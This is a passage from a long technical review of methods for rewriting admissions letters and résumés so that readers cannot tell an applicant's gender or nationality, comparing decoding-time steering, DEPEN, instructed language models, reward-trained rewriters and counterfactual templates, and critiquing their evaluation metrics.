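Most recent steering research is about making models less prejudiced, which isn't the same as hiding a person's gender or nationality. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Ur Raheem, 2026), a second model scores each word for fairness and fluency as the first model writes. In the most effective version, the second model also generates an explanation of what is wrong with a word, and the first model generates another. But the fairness score measures stereotyping, and a pronoun can reveal gender without being a stereotype. In one of Ur Raheem's illustrations, "her" scores 0.92 out of 1 for fairness and stays in the text.

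*Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) runs a model twice, with and without a passage that encourages a stereotype. The difference between the two sets of word scores shows the passage's effect, and the method subtracts part of it. In multiple-choice tests with Llama 3.1, a refined version reduced stereotyped answers from 61% to 23%, while deleting the passage reduced them to 18.5%. A letter has no such passage to delete, because the sentences that reveal gender often also contain the evidence of merit.

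Xia also tried adding a fixed direction to the model's hidden states, which made 97% of the answers unusable. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, got readable sentences from a similar technique. They found the main direction in which a model's hidden states differed between biased sentences and inclusive versions of them, then added it while the model wrote replies to sexist statements. All 47 replies began with "People of all gender identities", and Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan classed 25 of them as departing too far from the original. To rewrite sentences in gender-neutral language, they fine-tuned the model instead of steering it.

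In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) change a text's embedding instead of its words. They train an encoder to produce a new embedding that is independent of gender, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from the new one when also given the person's gender. They prove that if both parts work perfectly, the new embedding loses nothing except gender. But the proof assumes that everything else in the text is unrelated to gender, which isn't true of letters whose topics differ between men and women. The decoder can also turn a "female" embedding into a "male" one, but it has no neutral setting. The result is a list of numbers, so a committee couldn't read it, though it could help someone training a model to score applications.

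Among these newer methods, *JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the most similar to DEPEN. It hides who wrote a text by rewriting it with GPT2-XL, a fairly small model, using constrained decoding, which accepts only output that meets certain conditions. It performed competitively with GPT-3.5, a model about a hundred times larger, and the text never had to leave the user's computer. An admissions office could use similar conditions to require that a rewrite keep the phrase "found the error". However, *JAMDEC* is designed to disguise the referee's writing style, while the office would need to hide the applicant's gender.

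Newer systems for hiding personal attributes usually use instructed or fine-tuned models. *GRASP* (2026), for example, trains a model to rewrite a text repeatedly while an adversary tries to infer the writer's age, gender or location.

### Access and cost

Steering methods differ greatly in the access they need and in how much they slow the writing. Liu and colleagues measured the times below for the expert method and PPLM on a single graphics processor. The figure for the judge comes from Ur Raheem.

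| Method | What it needs from the large model | Cost compared with unsteered writing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding | Word probabilities | Almost the same |
| Expert and anti-expert | Word probabilities, and a vocabulary shared with the small models | 2 to 3.6 times as long |
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | About 270 times as long |
| Word-by-word judge | Text output only | At least twice as many model runs, plus the judge's |

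PPLM took 25 seconds to write 20 tokens. At that rate, a 400-word letter would take about 11 minutes, while plain GPT-2 would write it in two or three seconds. Newer hardware is faster, and DEPEN's BART model is smaller than the GPT-2 model in that test, but any method that calculates several gradients per word will be much slower than ordinary writing. PPLM and DEPEN also require a model whose weights the office can download. The expert method requires less access. Liu and colleagues used it on GPT-3 when OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

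Ur Raheem's system saves time by first prompting the model to check whether a word could reinforce a stereotype, and it runs the full procedure only if the answer is yes. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer was yes for 13% of words, so the running time stayed close to double the normal time. With Gemma 3, the answer was yes for 95% of words, so the check saved almost no time.

### Errors that the guiding classifier misses

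DEPEN relies on its classifier twice, first to choose which words to mask and then to steer the replacements. If the classifier hasn't learned that "humanitarian" suggests a woman, DEPEN won't mask the word or avoid writing it. The classifier may also give each group equal probability only because it can't interpret the text.

DEPEN also works one sentence at a time, and small leaks can add up over a letter. Suppose each of 20 rewritten sentences, read alone, leaves a 55% probability that the applicant is a woman. If the cues are independent and equal numbers of men and women apply, the odds multiply to (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. Someone who read the whole letter could then be 98% sure that the applicant is a woman.

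Some errors arise because a decoder writes from left to right and can't take back a token. In one letter, DEPEN had already written the "Her" of "Her desire for perfection" and then completed it as "Heragur's", an invented name. This removed the pronoun and kept the sentence grammatical, but a reader might take Heragur for the applicant or for someone else, and might guess a nationality from the name. In another letter, "he" became a code resembling the labels that had replaced people's names in the data. To catch such cases, He and colleagues suggest blocking proper nouns or adding rules. Blocking all proper nouns would also prevent the decoder from naming real universities, prizes and journals.

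He and colleagues warn that a malicious user could reverse the steering by maximising the neutralising loss instead of minimising it. This would add cues to a letter that make the applicant's gender or nationality more obvious.

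## Seven rewriting methods compared on the same admissions letters

The results so far come from tweets, hotel reviews, résumés and several kinds of letter, so they don't show which method works best. He et al. (November 2021) came closest to a direct comparison when they tested DEPEN, their system that masks revealing words and steers a model as it fills the gaps. But none of the methods they compared works by instructing a language model, as most newer systems do.

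### The letters and the task

The collection held 29,170 recommendation letters for 18,865 applicants to a US graduate programme. The records gave each applicant's gender (two classes), nationality (four groups) and admission decision. He and colleagues ran the comparison twice, once to hide gender and once to hide nationality.

They kept the admission decisions for testing and used an outcome classifier to predict from a letter whether the programme had admitted the applicant. If the classifier did as well on the rewritten letters as on the originals, He and colleagues took this as a sign that the rewriting had preserved the outcome signal.

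Four of the seven methods came from earlier work: rules that replace or delete listed words, weighted decoding, adversarial training, and the back-translation system of Xu and colleagues, which penalises revealing wording. The other three were the full DEPEN system, a version with only its masking, and a version with only its steering. The researchers measured the accuracy of the attribute and outcome classifiers, the fluency of each rewrite, and how much wording it shared with the original.

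### What the methods wrote

Before any rewriting, the attribute classifier was right about gender 92% of the time.

| Method | Result for gender | Example from the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Accuracy still 74% | "he is" became "they is" |
| Weighted decoding | Could swap one gender for the other | "lovely girl" became "young man" |
| Adversarial training | Hid very little | "adorable" became "third" |
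| Back-translation with a penalty | Hid little | "Her desire" became "His desire" |
| Masking only | Accuracy still about 75% | Gaps refilled with likely words |
| Steering only | Hid gender | Sentences unrelated to the originals |
| Full DEPEN | Accuracy 52% | "adorable" became "praiseworthy" |

Changing "lovely girl" to "young man" gets the gender wrong and drops the referee's compliment. A committee that read "young man" in one letter and "she" in another would wonder whether someone had mixed up the files.

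DEPEN replaced "adorable" with "praiseworthy", which is much better than the "third" that adversarial training produced. "Praiseworthy" fits the sentence, is still a compliment, and suggests neither gender. But "adorable" is about charm, which has no bearing on a doctorate, while "praiseworthy" suggests that the applicant did something to deserve praise. The rewrite therefore strengthens the application slightly, with a judgement that the referee never made. If referees call women "adorable" more often than men, edits like this would mostly favour women.

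In the nationality task, DEPEN replaced "extracurricular", a cue to an American student, with "social/cultural". This tells the reader more than deleting the word, as the rules do, but it is narrower than the original. For example, few people would call building robots or running marathons social or cultural. The replacement could also be a cue itself if referees in another country use it more often.

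DEPEN's oddest edit was the invented name "Heragur", which it wrote to complete a sentence that had begun with "Her".

### How well the methods hid the two attributes

On accuracy alone, DEPEN did far better with gender than with nationality.

| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy of a uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy on the original letters | 0.92 | 0.75 |
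| Accuracy after full DEPEN | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Share of the advantage over guessing removed | 95% | 46% |

Both final scores are 0.52, which is close to chance for gender but about twice the rate of uniform guessing for nationality. DEPEN removed less than half of the classifier's advantage on the nationality task.

Nationality may be harder to hide because the cues are spread more widely. Referees often come from the same country as the applicant, so their English can suggest a nationality in every sentence, even in the words that DEPEN leaves unmasked. Universities, competitions and grading systems also differ between countries.

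The way DEPEN steers may contribute too. Its loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from equal, whereas accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Suppose the classifier gives the right nationality a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each. The loss is then 1.389, close to the minimum of 1.386, but the classifier is still correct. If this happened in every letter, the classifier would be 100% accurate even though DEPEN had nearly reached its target.

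These comparisons with guessing all assume classes of about equal size. He and colleagues worked in the computer science department of the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). *Department of Computer Science and Engineering*, an undated profile in the education guide Peterson's, lists that department's graduate students as 74% male. In a test set with the same proportions, a program that always answered "male" would score 0.74, the same as the classifier scored after the rules were applied. The rules might then have hidden gender almost completely, whereas in a balanced set the same score would mean that they left more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Similarly, if 52% of the test letters were for one nationality, the final nationality score of 0.52 would be no better than always naming that group.

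Even in a balanced set, a classifier accuracy near 0.5 doesn't prove that the letters are neutral. A rewriter could change half of the letters to the opposite gender and leave the rest alone. The classifier would then be right half the time, but every letter would still state a gender, and half would state the wrong one. DEPEN's loss doesn't reward this, but weighted decoding has no such safeguard, so a fall in accuracy with that method could come partly from letters like the one about the "young man".

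A new classifier trained on the rewritten letters might also detect cues that the test classifier missed. A score of 0.52 is therefore good evidence that DEPEN removed the cues the test classifier used, but weaker evidence that it removed other cues.

### Whether the letters still predicted admission

The outcome classifier was right only 63% to 67% of the time even on the original letters, and He and colleagues give no base rate for this measure.

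How good those figures are depends on what share of the test letters were for admitted applicants. According to UCSD (2025), its computer science department has admitted slightly under 10% of applicants in recent years. Peterson's gives 19% (1,165 of 6,272 applications). If the test letters came from a pool like either of these, always answering "rejected" would be right about 90% or 81% of the time, much more often than the outcome classifier was. If the researchers chose the test set so that half the letters were for admitted applicants, the classifier was 13 to 17 percentage points better than guessing.

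Low accuracy is unsurprising, because a committee doesn't decide from one letter. UCSD also lists grades, test scores, English tests and the applicant's statement among its criteria, and for doctoral applicants it also matters whether their research interests match a professor's. An applicant with a strong letter may be rejected because nobody in the department works on her subject, and her letter is then labeled "rejected" in the training data.

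The results for steering alone are the clearest sign that the measure doesn't work. Steering alone produced sentences that had little to do with the originals, so the outcome classifier's score should have fallen sharply if it measured how much content survived. In the nationality task, the score was still 0.62, at most five points below the score on real letters.

One possible explanation is that 62% of the test letters belonged to the larger class, so a classifier that learned nothing from the text could score 0.62 by always predicting that class. Another is that the classifier relied on something other than evidence of merit, such as sentence length, which even a nonsensical rewrite might preserve. It might also have used traces of nationality, if the programme admitted some nationalities more often than others. In that case, a rewriter that kept all the evidence of merit but hid nationality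 perfectly would score worse than one that revealed it.

The measure would also miss rare but serious errors. Suppose the test set is balanced and the outcome classifier is right 65% of the time. If a rewriter destroyed all the evidence in one letter out of 20, the classifier would have to guess on those letters, but its overall accuracy would fall only to about 64%. Such a small drop would be easy to miss, but in a collection of this size it would mean that nearly 1,500 letters had become worthless. Changing "found the error" to "helped to correct" would affect the score even less.

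### Shared wording and BLEU

Another check on content is BLEU, a measure that researchers designed for machine translation. It counts how many of the word sequences in one text also appear in another:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the rewrite's single words that also appear in the original, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The factor B lowers the score if the rewrite is shorter than the original and is 1 otherwise. An exact copy scores 1.

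A bad rewrite can get a higher BLEU score than a good one, as the invented sentence about the delightful colleague shows. The good rewrite, "The applicant works well with others and in the first term found the error that had spoiled two years of our measurements", shares 15 of its 22 words with the original and has a BLEU score of about 0.52, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Changing only "found" to "missed" in the original produces a sentence that still reveals the applicant's gender and turns her discovery into a failure, but its BLEU score is about 0.87.

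BLEU penalises every changed word, intended or not. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) built a test around this fault in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. For each source sentence, they prepared one rewrite that changed the style heavily but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. For example, the second rewrite of a headline about a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil described a lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Human judges rated how well each of the 500 rewrites kept the content. Many of the usual similarity measures did not correlate with those ratings.

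The same measures had done reasonably well on older collections of rewrites. Pauli and colleagues suggest that this was due to the choice of examples. If the rewriters that make the fewest content errors also happen to change the fewest words, a measure of copying will seem to track accuracy.

BLEU did better than that on the output of real systems, but still poorly. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of English sentences whose tone a model had changed. BLEU's correlation with the ratings for content was 0.24 when the task was to reverse a positive or negative opinion, and 0.14 when it was to remove offensive language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A comparison of sentence embeddings reached 0.54 and 0.28 on the same tasks, and the language model GPT-4 reached 0.42 and 0.46. Hiding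 gender should usually require fewer changes than either task.

BLEU is still useful for catching methods that change too much. He et al. wanted small edits, so a very low score would rightly count against a method such as steering alone. A high score is much less informative, because the unedited letter would score highest.

### Fluency and the invented name

For fluency, He and colleagues used a score based on a masked language model, a network such as BERT that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes the method. The software hides each token of a sentence in turn, asks the model how probable the missing token is, and adds up the logarithms:

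PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens in W)

PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood, and a score closer to zero means a more predictable sentence. In that paper's tests, BERT's scores matched or beat those from GPT-2, a model of similar size that reads only from left to right. Short sentences tend to score higher because every extra token lowers the sum, so dividing by sentence length makes comparisons fairer.

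The score is inflated for words missing from BERT's vocabulary, such as "Heragur". BERT splits these words into pieces and hides one piece at a time, so the other pieces help it guess the hidden one. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed this problem and proposed hiding the later pieces of the same word as well.

Suppose BERT splits the invented name into "Her", "ag" and "ur" and predicts each piece with the other two visible, giving probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The name then adds log(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4), or −3.7, to the score. If "Their" had a probability of 0.02 in the same place, it would add −3.9, so the invented name would count as slightly more fluent than a real pronoun. If the pieces after the one being predicted were hidden as well, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.01 and 0.4, and the name would add −8.5.

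The same fault could make the rewrite in which DEPEN replaced "he" with a code resembling a placeholder for a name look better than it is. Even a well-designed fluency score would not detect the "young man", because that phrase is good English. A letter could therefore score well on all four measures even if a referee would refuse to sign it.

### What later researchers added

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. He and colleagues released their code, but anyone rerunning it would also need a large collection of confidential letters linked to admission decisions.

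The closest later work, the study of residency letters by Alexander and colleagues, had neither a rewriting model nor the programme's decisions. Its classifier was almost never wrong about whole letters that still contained pronouns, which is a reason to be careful with the starting figure of 0.92 for the admissions letters. That figure may be lower because DEPEN's classifier works on single sentences, many of which contain no pronoun. If so, even the original score understates what a reader would learn from the whole letter.

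DEPEN's creators changed direction within a year. *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that keeping a text's meaning through this kind of rewriting is "often challenging". Its example is a man who is a congressman and sings well. If a program hides "he" and "congressman" because both suggest a man, a model asked for his profession may answer "singer".

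Their new method limits which words a classifier may use, without changing the text. One network estimates the probability, *g*, that a word is needed to identify the person's gender, and another does the same for the profession. The method turns each probability into a score, −log(1 − *g*), which is 2.3 when *g* is 0.9 and 0.1 when *g* is 0.1. Training penalizes the classifier for relying on a word to identify the profession if the word's gender score exceeds a set threshold. The classifier therefore learns to rely more on words that reveal less about gender, such as "teaches" instead of "professor".

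They tested this on short online biographies covering 28 professions. A classifier identified the right profession 81% of the time with the full text and 80% with the new method. When another classifier had only the words that the method used, its F1 score for identifying gender fell from 0.98 to 0.38. Adversarial training also made gender hard to identify, but its accuracy for professions was only 36%. The new method's results are better than DEPEN's, though on a clearer task, since a biography usually reveals a person's profession. The method doesn't help a human committee, however, because the biography still contains every cue.

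*InterFair* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) lets people correct the classifier in plain English, for example by telling it that a name has nothing to do with a profession. Ten volunteers worked through 500 biographies. When they could change only which words the classifier used, the F1 score for gender fell from 0.38 to 0.30. When they could also change its answer, accuracy for professions rose from 80% to 85%. Some of that gain may simply come from people reading the biography and noticing that the classifier was wrong.

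## Rewriting with instructed or fine-tuned large language models

Every method in that comparison depends on a word list or specially trained models. An office can now describe the rewrite it wants to a general language model in plain English and get one back in seconds. This is the easiest approach to use, but it places fewer limits than most on how the software can change what a letter claims.

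### A single instruction

An instruction for recommendation letters might read:

> Rewrite this letter so that a reader cannot tell the applicant's gender or nationality. Change only the words that reveal either. Keep every fact, figure and comparison, and keep each judgement as strong as it is now. Add nothing.

A capable model can avoid many of the faults of find-and-replace. It can identify who each pronoun refers to, so "Professor Ruiz said that she had never seen her lose patience" can become "Professor Ruiz said that she had never seen the applicant lose patience". It can also change "her husband" to "a spouse" while keeping a mention of a patient's mother unchanged.

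The weak point in the instruction is the word "reveal", which doesn't specify what to change. The model will almost certainly change "she" but may leave "delightful". An office can add to the instruction a list of implicit cues found in its own letters.

Examples may help more than a longer instruction. *GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) combines a language model with case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar ones and adapting their solutions. Soundararajan and Delany rewrote biographies to hide gender, trained a classifier on the rewritten text to predict each person's occupation, and measured how much its gender bias fell.

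| Rewriting method | Fall in bias, nurses | Fall in bias, surgeons | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 44% | 12% | Somewhat worse |
| GenWriter | 89% | 62% | Maintained |

These figures measure the bias of a classifier trained on the biographies, not how well someone could still guess gender from the text. But the gap between the two methods suggests that an instruction alone is far from enough. Retrieval also eases the shortage of training examples, because an office might need only a few dozen approved rewrites. People would have to write those, though, and they tend to overlook implicit cues.

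### Guessing and editing in turn

Staab and colleagues proposed a loop that searches each text afresh for the cues. They designed it to protect people who post online, but it would work in much the same way on a letter.

One model, the guesser, reads the letter about the delightful colleague, infers that the applicant is probably a woman, and lists "She", "her" and "delightful" as clues. A second model, the editor, takes the letter and the clues and rewrites the phrases that contain them. The guesser then checks the new version. If it now lists "works well with others" as a clue, the editor revises the letter again. The loop ends when the guesser can no longer infer the applicant's gender, or after a fixed number of rounds. The same general model can do both jobs with different instructions.

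The clues let a person see why each phrase changed. They also depend on context, so the guesser can flag "beautiful" in "beautiful person" and ignore it in "beautiful work". However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its guess.

The loop should stop when the guesser is unsure, not when it guesses wrong, because an editor can cause a wrong guess by making a woman sound like a man. Even then, a model that has to name clues will usually find some, and once "delightful" is gone it may pick "research" or "leadership", so each extra round risks removing evidence of merit. Giving the editor the office's criteria and letting it keep relevant phrases would reduce that risk.

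The loop is likely to miss cues that show up only across a collection of texts. "Fachkraft" was the strongest sign of a woman in the German résumés that Leininger and colleagues studied, but the word doesn't look female in a single résumé, so a guesser that reads one résumé at a time is unlikely to identify it. Finding such cues requires a classifier trained on many texts.

### Training a rewriter with a reward

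A loop repeats its work for every letter, while reinforcement learning does more of the work in advance. The software scores attempts by a model and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. After training, the model needs only one pass per text.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, trained a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters in this way. A program first lists the names and other identifiers in the text and checks whether its style is unusual. The model receives the text with these results and writes several versions. Before each version, it lists the identifiers it has found, the attributes a reader might infer and the edits it plans to make. The software deletes this reasoning from the final text. The process resembles the guess-and-edit loop, carried out within a single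 model.

Each version *y* of a text *x* then earns a reward with five parts:

R(*y*) = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + λ₄r₄ + λ₅r₅

The weights λ add up to 1 and set how much each part counts:

| Part | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| r₁, meaning | Similarity between the embeddings of *x* and *y* |
| r₂, length | exp(−α((\|*y*\| − \|*x*\|)/\|*x*\|)²), highest when the lengths match |
| r₃, format | Following the required layout |
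| r₄, names | −(names in both texts)/(names in *x*), highest when no name survives |
| r₅, style | For unusual texts, resembling earlier rewrites; for ordinary ones, differing from them |

In the second row, \|*x*\| and \|*y*\| are the lengths in tokens and α sets how strict the rule is. If α is 4, a rewrite that is 10% shorter than the original scores 0.96, and one that is half as long scores 0.37. For r₄, "names" includes people, places, organisations and products. A rewrite that keeps one of three names scores about −0.33.

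The reward would need changes to suit recommendation letters. The names part would penalise a rewrite for keeping the name of the journal that published the applicant's paper. The meaning part would probably change very little if a rewrite replaced "found the error" with "helped to correct". No part measures gender directly, so the training hides gender only as far as a change of style does. An office could replace r₅ with the negative of DEPEN's neutralising loss, so that the model received a higher reward when an attribute classifier was unsure.

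After this rewriting, a classifier predicted the gender of tweet writers with an F1 score of 0.36, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 after three other rewriting methods. Its F1 score for classifying tweets as positive or negative was 0.82, slightly above the best of the other methods. 8% of the names remained, compared with 17% to 82% after the other methods.

The gender score of 0.36 is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues list no score beside it for the unedited tweets. If it is a macro F1 and the two genders were about equally common, it is close to the 0.33 that a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label. The rewriting may have removed the gender cues, or it may have made the tweets so unlike the classifier's training data that the classifier stopped working.

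### Writing a new text from notes

In a more drastic design, the model that writes the final version never receives the original text. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, SEAMS, built to let universities share students' forum posts without revealing who wrote them.

A small model condenses each post into bullet points. Another turns the post into a template, with slots such as "[concept or knowledge]" in place of the academic content. The software then finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five groups, with each student's posts all in the same group. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, writes five versions from the same bullet points and template, each in the style of a different group. The software computes a style embedding for each version, averages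 the five, adds a little random noise and keeps the version closest to the result. One student's habits can therefore shape only one of the five versions, and the software is unlikely to choose one with an unusual style.

Li and colleagues also let software improve the instruction that produces the bullet points. It tried different wordings and scored the results:

score = meaning + 0.5 × recovery − 0.6 × style − 0.4 × excess length

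Here "meaning" is how similar the bullet points are in content to the post, "recovery" is how much of the post's wording a model can reconstruct from them, and "style" is how much they still sound like the writer. "Excess length" counts only when the bullet points exceed 30% of the post's length. This kind of search changes the instruction but not the model's weights, so it takes less computation than fine-tuning. An office could add a penalty for gender cues. Li and colleagues ran the search on public posts, so no confidential text went into it.

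To test what survived the rewriting, they trained classifiers on the rewritten posts and tried them on original ones. One task was judging the level of thinking in questions from a US university, and another was rating how confused students sounded in posts from Stanford's online courses. They measured leakage by having an attacker rank thousands of students by how likely each was to have written a post. The attacker scores 1 for ranking the true author first, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth and so on. The table shows the attacker's average score divided by the score expected from random ranking, so 1 means that nothing leaked.

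| Version | Change in task score, university | Attacker's score, university | Change in task score, online courses | Attacker's score, online courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | – | 70 | – | 200 |
| SEAMS | −1.8 | 35 | −0.3 | 88 |
| Bullet points and template only | −3.1 | 22 | −3.0 | 81 |
| Plain paraphrase | −0.4 | 21 | −1.1 | 54 |

SEAMS roughly halved the attacker's score and lost at most 1.8 points of task performance on all three collections, the third being posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. But the attacker still did 35 to 88 times better than chance. The plain paraphrase, from a method named DP-Prompt, hid the author better on both the university questions and the online courses. It also kept more of the task performance on the university questions, while the difference on the online courses was within the variation between runs.

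SEAMS has an advantage only if the rewrite has to sound like a student. People rated its version closer to the original writer's style than the paraphrase in 67% of judgements. An admissions office doesn't need to preserve how a referee or applicant sounds, so the simpler paraphrasing method looks better for its purpose.

When the attacker matched posts by subject matter, no kind of rewriting reduced its success much, because a faithful rewrite keeps the subject. Topics that suggest an applicant's gender would survive rewriting for the same reason.

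The bullet points can lose too much. When the model had only the bullet points, without a template or example posts, task performance fell by 5.6 points on the university questions and 10.1 points on the online courses. Confusion is largely a matter of tone, which the bullet points are designed to remove. Praise also depends on tone, and "Found an error in the measurements" could summarize either an enthusiastic letter or a grudging one.

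### When the model has the person's name

A language model given an applicant's name can add gender cues that the source did not contain. Leininger and colleagues isolated this effect with their German résumés by changing only the name between versions of a profile. The profiles contained no genders, ethnicities, employers or dates, and every imaginary applicant was the same age, so any consistent difference between the men's and women's résumés must have come from the names.

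Résumés written by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini still revealed gender clearly after the researchers had removed names and gendered job titles. Those written by three sizes of the open Qwen 3 models revealed less, with classifier AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier relied on an average of only five words. The men's and women's résumés showed no consistent difference in agentic or communal language overall, so a check for stereotyped adjectives would have missed most of the leakage.

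Ethnicity was much harder to recover, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58. One of the few cues was the phrase "Türkisch (Muttersprache)" ("Turkish (mother tongue)"), which the models may have inferred from the name. In a real résumé, such a line might list a language that the applicant doesn't speak. Leininger and colleagues had told the models to make realistic assumptions where the profile lacked details, which encourages this kind of invention.

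A larger study in English, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in November 2026. The researchers used six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. They varied the applicant's gender and kept everything else the same. After they removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing if the genders were equally common.

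The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. This differs from the German result, perhaps because of the language, the models or the way each study signalled gender. The prompts in the main experiment stated the applicant's gender outright, and names did not always produce the same pattern in a separate test (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). The 81% figure therefore applies when a model is told the applicant's gender, which a name usually signals less directly.

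Models can also change the facts. Stanford University (2025) describes research in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for imaginary men and women from the same initial information and made the women younger and less experienced. Checking a text against a list of gendered words would not reveal changes like these.

All three studies had models write résumés from scratch, which lets them invent far more than editing a finished letter would. Antipov reports that in the PNAS study, the differences in content shrank when the models received detailed information about education and experience. A rewriter that changes ten phrases should therefore add fewer cues than one that composes a new letter from notes.

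Asking a model to be neutral is a poor safeguard. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré notes that this request had almost no effect in the PNAS study, and that many companies rely on such instructions.

### Removing the name first

The practical rule is to remove the name before giving the text to a model. Leininger and colleagues give applicants similar advice, although they didn't test it. In their experiment, removing the names would have made all versions of a profile identical, so the model's output could have differed only by chance.

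Real letters contain other cues, so the office should remove as many explicit ones as it can at the same time. A program can replace the applicant's name, titles and pronouns throughout the file and pass the result to the model. Clumsy replacements matter less here than when the edited text went straight to a reader. If the program produces "they is not a keen lover of basketball", the model can fix the grammar without access to the original pronoun. The office must also delete the name from file names, email headers and any instructions it sends with the letter.

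The rule will protect some applicants better than others. The tools that find names miss Asian names more often than white names, so more of the names that suggest a nationality would reach the model. Searching the text for the name the office has on record avoids part of this problem.

A guess-and-edit loop seems to break the rule, because the guesser has to infer the applicant's gender. The office can limit the harm by giving the editor only the phrases to change. The instruction "rewrite 'delightful'" reveals less about the applicant's gender than "'delightful' suggests a woman".

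### Invented and inflated praise

A language model can also make a letter more favorable than the original. If asked to describe the discovery in neutral and professional language, it might write, "The applicant demonstrated exceptional analytical ability by independently identifying a critical error." This hides gender, but it adds "exceptional" and "independently", which the referee never wrote, and omits the two years of spoiled measurements. If a model does this to every letter, lukewarm references start to look like strong ones and the committee loses a way to tell applicants apart.

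Some of the simpler systems that Li and colleagues tested often added stock text such as "[Your Name]", and one turned a forum post into something like an email. The plain paraphrase made informal posts more formal. In a reference letter, that change could make a friendly referee sound distant.

The safest constraint is to have the model return a list of edits instead of a whole letter. Each edit gives the original phrase, a replacement and a reason. An ordinary program then makes those changes and copies everything else exactly. For the invented letter, the list might have three entries, for "She is a delightful colleague", "her first term" and "she found". The program can also reject any edit that changes a protected phrase, such as a grade, a prize or "found the error".

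Edit lists work less well for style and topics, which are spread over the whole text. If an office needs a complete rewrite, it can have another model check that every claim in the rewrite follows from the original, and that every claim in the original follows from the rewrite. The first check would catch "exceptional" and "independently". It might miss "helped to correct", because someone who found an error did, in a sense, help to correct it. The second check would catch that change, because "helped to correct" doesn't imply that the applicant found anything.

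The model doing the comparison can also make mistakes, so a person should still approve the result. The referee is the best person to do this, because only they know whether "works well with others" is a fair substitute for "delightful". With a list of edits, they can check ten pairs of phrases in a minute or two.

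## Writing male and female versions of the same application

Software that finds the words revealing an applicant's gender can replace them with male or female forms as easily as with neutral ones. A single swapped version would mislead a committee, so researchers use these counterfactual versions in pairs. They compare a model's scores for the two versions to measure its bias, train a model on both versions, or average the two scores.

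### Filling in either gender

Isley and colleagues built their versions from templates. A language model copied each résumé, essay and recommendation letter exactly, but put a marker around every word that revealed the applicant's gender. Each marker listed the original word and three alternatives. For the letter about the delightful colleague, they would be:

| Original | Neutral | Male | Female |
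|---|---|---|---|
| She (is a delightful colleague) | They | He | She |
| her (first term) | their | his | her |
| she (found the error) | they | he | she |

The model should not mark "delightful". The instructions were to mark pronouns, titles, kinship terms such as "daughter", gendered job titles and single-sex organisations, and to ignore implicit cues, such as nursing or ballet, and any word about someone other than the applicant. In "Professor Ruiz said that she had never seen her lose patience", the model should mark only "her". If a referee and an applicant share a first name, it should mark only the applicant's.

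Separate markers cover names, nicknames, email addresses and social media handles. The program fills them with the name of a randomly chosen past applicant of the required gender from the same country. The country has to match because applications often mention it, and renaming a Vietnamese woman "Greg Wilson" would appear to change her nationality as well as her gender. Even a name from the same country can suggest a different religion or ethnic group.

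A second model then looked for missed cues, and an ordinary program checked that putting the original words back reproduced the document exactly. The first model repaired any errors, and the cycle continued until fewer than 0.005% of the files had unresolved problems, which people dealt with.

A template ensures that the two versions differ only in their gender markers. Asking a model to rewrite the whole text is simpler but doesn't ensure this. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Llama 3 to swap the gender in records of older people receiving care in London. The model also tended to correct spelling, so Rickman first had it make a clean copy of each record, then swapped the gender in that copy. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, ignoring gendered words.

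Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or a sex-specific medical history, such as a mastectomy, because they had no sensible counterpart. Removing these, along with duplicates, very long records and mismatched pairs, reduced 2,030 records to 617 pairs. This kind of selection can distort a test because it removes some of the cases in which a person's gender may matter most.

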